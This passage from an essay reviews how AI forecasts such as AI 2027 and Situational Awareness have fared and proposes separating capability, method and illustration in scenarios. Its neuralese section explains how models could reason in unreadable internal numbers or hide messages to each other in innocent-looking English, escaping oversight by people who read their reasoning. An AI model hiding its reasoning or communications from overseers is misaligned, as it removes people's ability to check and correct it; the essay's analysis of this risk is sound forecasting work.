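The person who runs the tracker thinks risks are arriving earlier than the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious security flaws in April 2026. The tracker compares it with Agent-2, which the scenario describes as a formidable hacker in early 2027, and so counts it as nearly a year early. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also compares Mythos with Agent-2, but it quotes another line in which Agent-1 is already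 "a good hacker" in late 2025. Compared with Agent-1, Mythos was a few months late. A long scenario may contain several lines that fit an event, so whether the event counts as early or late depends on which line you choose.

A single figure for pace makes sense only if the same events are happening in roughly the same order as in the scenario. It can't describe a world where revenue is ahead, benchmarks are behind and the Chinese government hasn't acted as predicted. The most important predictions also haven't been tested. One reader on Second Thoughts calls the scenario "two stories", with things carrying on more or less normally until early 2027 and then AI suddenly taking over most office work. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight lines and were much less certain about what follows, so good marks so far are mostly evidence that trends continued.

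The second story may already be behind schedule. In a central version of the scenario's trajectory, by the end of 2026 AI should have an 80 percent chance of completing coding tasks that take a person three weeks. METR estimated in November that AI had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about one week.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic, but being 25 or 35 percent too fast may be a smaller error than many cautious people made.

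### Reasoning that nobody can read

The most important method claim in the scenario is about "neuralese". A language model has a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of reasoning forces it to write something down and read it back. Each piece of text it writes comes from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and therefore carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

Each layer of a model passes on a list of several thousand numbers, which may hold over a thousand times as much information as a token of text. A model that fed this list back into its own early layers could think for a long time without writing anything, so people could no longer check on it by reading its written reasoning, as they do now.

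Researchers at Meta had tried neuralese in 2024, but Kokotajlo and colleagues believed that no leading company was using it in its best models. They attributed this to inefficient training. A model learning from an ordinary sentence can practise predicting every word at once, because the whole sentence is already there, but with neuralese it would have to finish each step before starting the next. They expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and more of the training would come after the stage where models learn to predict text.

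AI 2027's prediction of neuralese is a mechanism forecast, with a date and a reason. AI 2027 also says that if neuralese doesn't arrive, something "functionally similar" might. Models could learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or to hide messages to each other in innocent-looking English. The story requires that people can no longer tell what an AI is thinking by reading its reasoning. That is a claim about function, and neuralese is one way it could come true. The story would be much more hopeful if the AIs that automated research still thought in honest English, because people would find it easier to notice when something had gone wrong.

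The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning. This finding supports the claim about function, but it does not show whether any company has adopted neuralese.

The scenario's claims about methods in 2025 were less daring. One was that companies would write a document describing how a model should behave and use other AIs to train the model to follow it. AI Futures Project admits that this was already true when the scenario came out. Another was that companies would update models so often that "finishes training" would stop meaning much. The group thinks this claim has held up, since several of OpenAI's models were probably built on the same base. One reader took the claim to mean retraining every day or week and gave it a B or B-minus.

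The prediction about hacking was better because it was right about both the capability and where it came from. The scenario predicted that AI would become good at breaking into computers through the same training that taught it to write code and browse the web. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic's security testers said that Mythos's skills had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

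### Two older scenarios

Since most of the interesting method claims in *AI 2027* aren't due, older scenarios are a better test. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores its predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
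|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That is 19 of 35 completely correct, or 54 percent. (The scorecard's printed totals for the other two columns are each one too low.) The share falls from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, as you might expect when each year of the story builds on the last.

The successes that Kokotajlo and his co-authors mention aren't mainly about capabilities. Two are methods: getting models to reason step by step in writing and letting them compute for longer to improve their answers. A third is an input, training runs that cost $100 million, and the fourth is American restrictions on exporting AI chips. Kokotajlo also reviewed the essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). One of his misses was about impact, as he has acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't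 been as effective as he feared.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is a 165-page argument rather than a story about an invented company. It predicts that more computing and better algorithms will each add about half an order of magnitude to effective computing power every year, for a combined increase of about tenfold. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that a government project and an intelligence explosion will follow.

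An independent scorecard from mid-2026, written with a lot of help from Claude, covers eight of his main predictions. It rates three as on track: that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work, that effective compute would grow as he described, and that investment would soar. It lists two as still open, including AGI by 2027, and two as too early to judge. It marks one as wrong, the prediction that open models, which anybody can download, would fade because the leading companies would keep their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026 the best open models were three to six months behind.

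A commenter objected that open models are still well behind the frontier and that investors evidently believe in the leading companies' advantage. The scorecard's author conceded that the prediction hadn't missed by much, since Aschenbrenner could be read as saying only that the very best models would stay proprietary. But Aschenbrenner wanted governments to lock down the labs so that rivals couldn't catch up, which makes much less sense if rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later. The wrong mechanism weakened his advice, even though his capability forecast was doing well.

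Todd's own forecast from March 2025 was similarly mixed. He named four things that would keep driving progress until 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and software that turns them into agents. All four have kept working so far, but his numbers for capabilities at the end of 2026 were too low.

There is little sign here that claims about methods do worse than claims about capabilities over a few years. But the evidence is thin, because the forecasters chose which successes to mention, nobody sorted the 35 predictions from 2021 by type, and a claim that a method will "keep working" is easier to satisfy than a claim that it will produce a particular score. The claims about politics and public opinion look weaker than either.

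### Too much mechanism or too little?

Marcus complains that *AI 2027* depends on too many unlikely events and that it doesn't explain how they would happen, two objections that seem to conflict. He objects that each new agent is more impressive than the last with "no actual means" of building it, and compares the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 to the positronic brain in *Star Trek*.

The comparison is a bit unfair to one of them, iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra computing to get better answers from a model, for example by running many copies and keeping the best results. Distillation trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less computing. You then repeat both steps. AlphaGo learned to play Go in much this way. It is doubtful whether the method will work when nobody can easily check the answers. Marcus does press this point, noting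 that companies can generate endless mathematics problems with known solutions, but nobody knows how to do the same for the effects of a 30 percent tariff.

His two complaints are compatible, because a forecaster can give a mechanism as a reason without predicting it, as the chip engineer did with leaking transistors. A writer could explain three ways in which AI might learn from tasks without clear answers, and predict that one of them will work without saying which. This is hard to do in a story, because the writer has to describe particular events happening at particular times.

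*AI 2027* does include some of this reasoning in expandable boxes and separate supplements. Marcus calls the supplement on when AI will surpass human programmers thoughtful and notes that its forecasters all allowed for a much later date, but he thinks this uncertainty is missing from the story. He also worries that vivid stories frighten hawks in Washington and Beijing and help AI companies raise money, and so speed up the race that the writers want to slow down. That claim would be hard to test, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments do suggest that many readers will take a detailed story for a probable one.

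Even co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about when the Automated Coder will arrive. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A story in which it arrives in one particular month can't show this disagreement.

### One paragraph in layers

In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to discover neuralese and a better way to learn from solved problems. The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. The same passage could separate what the writers are predicting from what they are imagining. The probabilities here are invented:

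- **Capability.** By the end of 2028, an AI company will have a system that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, much faster and for less money. Unreleased systems count, and outside evaluators with access to the company decide. Probability: 50 percent.
- **Method, if the capability arrives by then.** The first such system will do most of its reasoning in lists of numbers that people can't read (30 percent), in text that people can't follow (20 percent), or in ordinary language that people can follow (50 percent).
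- **Illustration.** It is March 2027, and OpenBrain has just switched on 200,000 copies of Agent-3. Its engineers arrive in the morning to find a week's work finished and no notes explaining how.

The chance of a superhuman coder that thinks in neuralese by the end of 2028 is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. The chance of one whose reasoning people can't follow, for either reason, is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If the system thinks in an invented language instead, the capability forecast is still right, and a judge can score the method separately, as with the three routes to a function. The 200,000 copies don't affect anyone's score.

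The middle layer could easily grow too long. A writer can keep it short by asking whether readers would act differently if a particular mechanism were wrong. An official deciding how to supervise AI would prepare differently if people could read a system's reasoning, so the claim that they can deserves a probability. The official probably doesn't need to know which learning algorithm OpenBrain uses, though a rival lab might. The staffer's memo can stay in the story without a probability.
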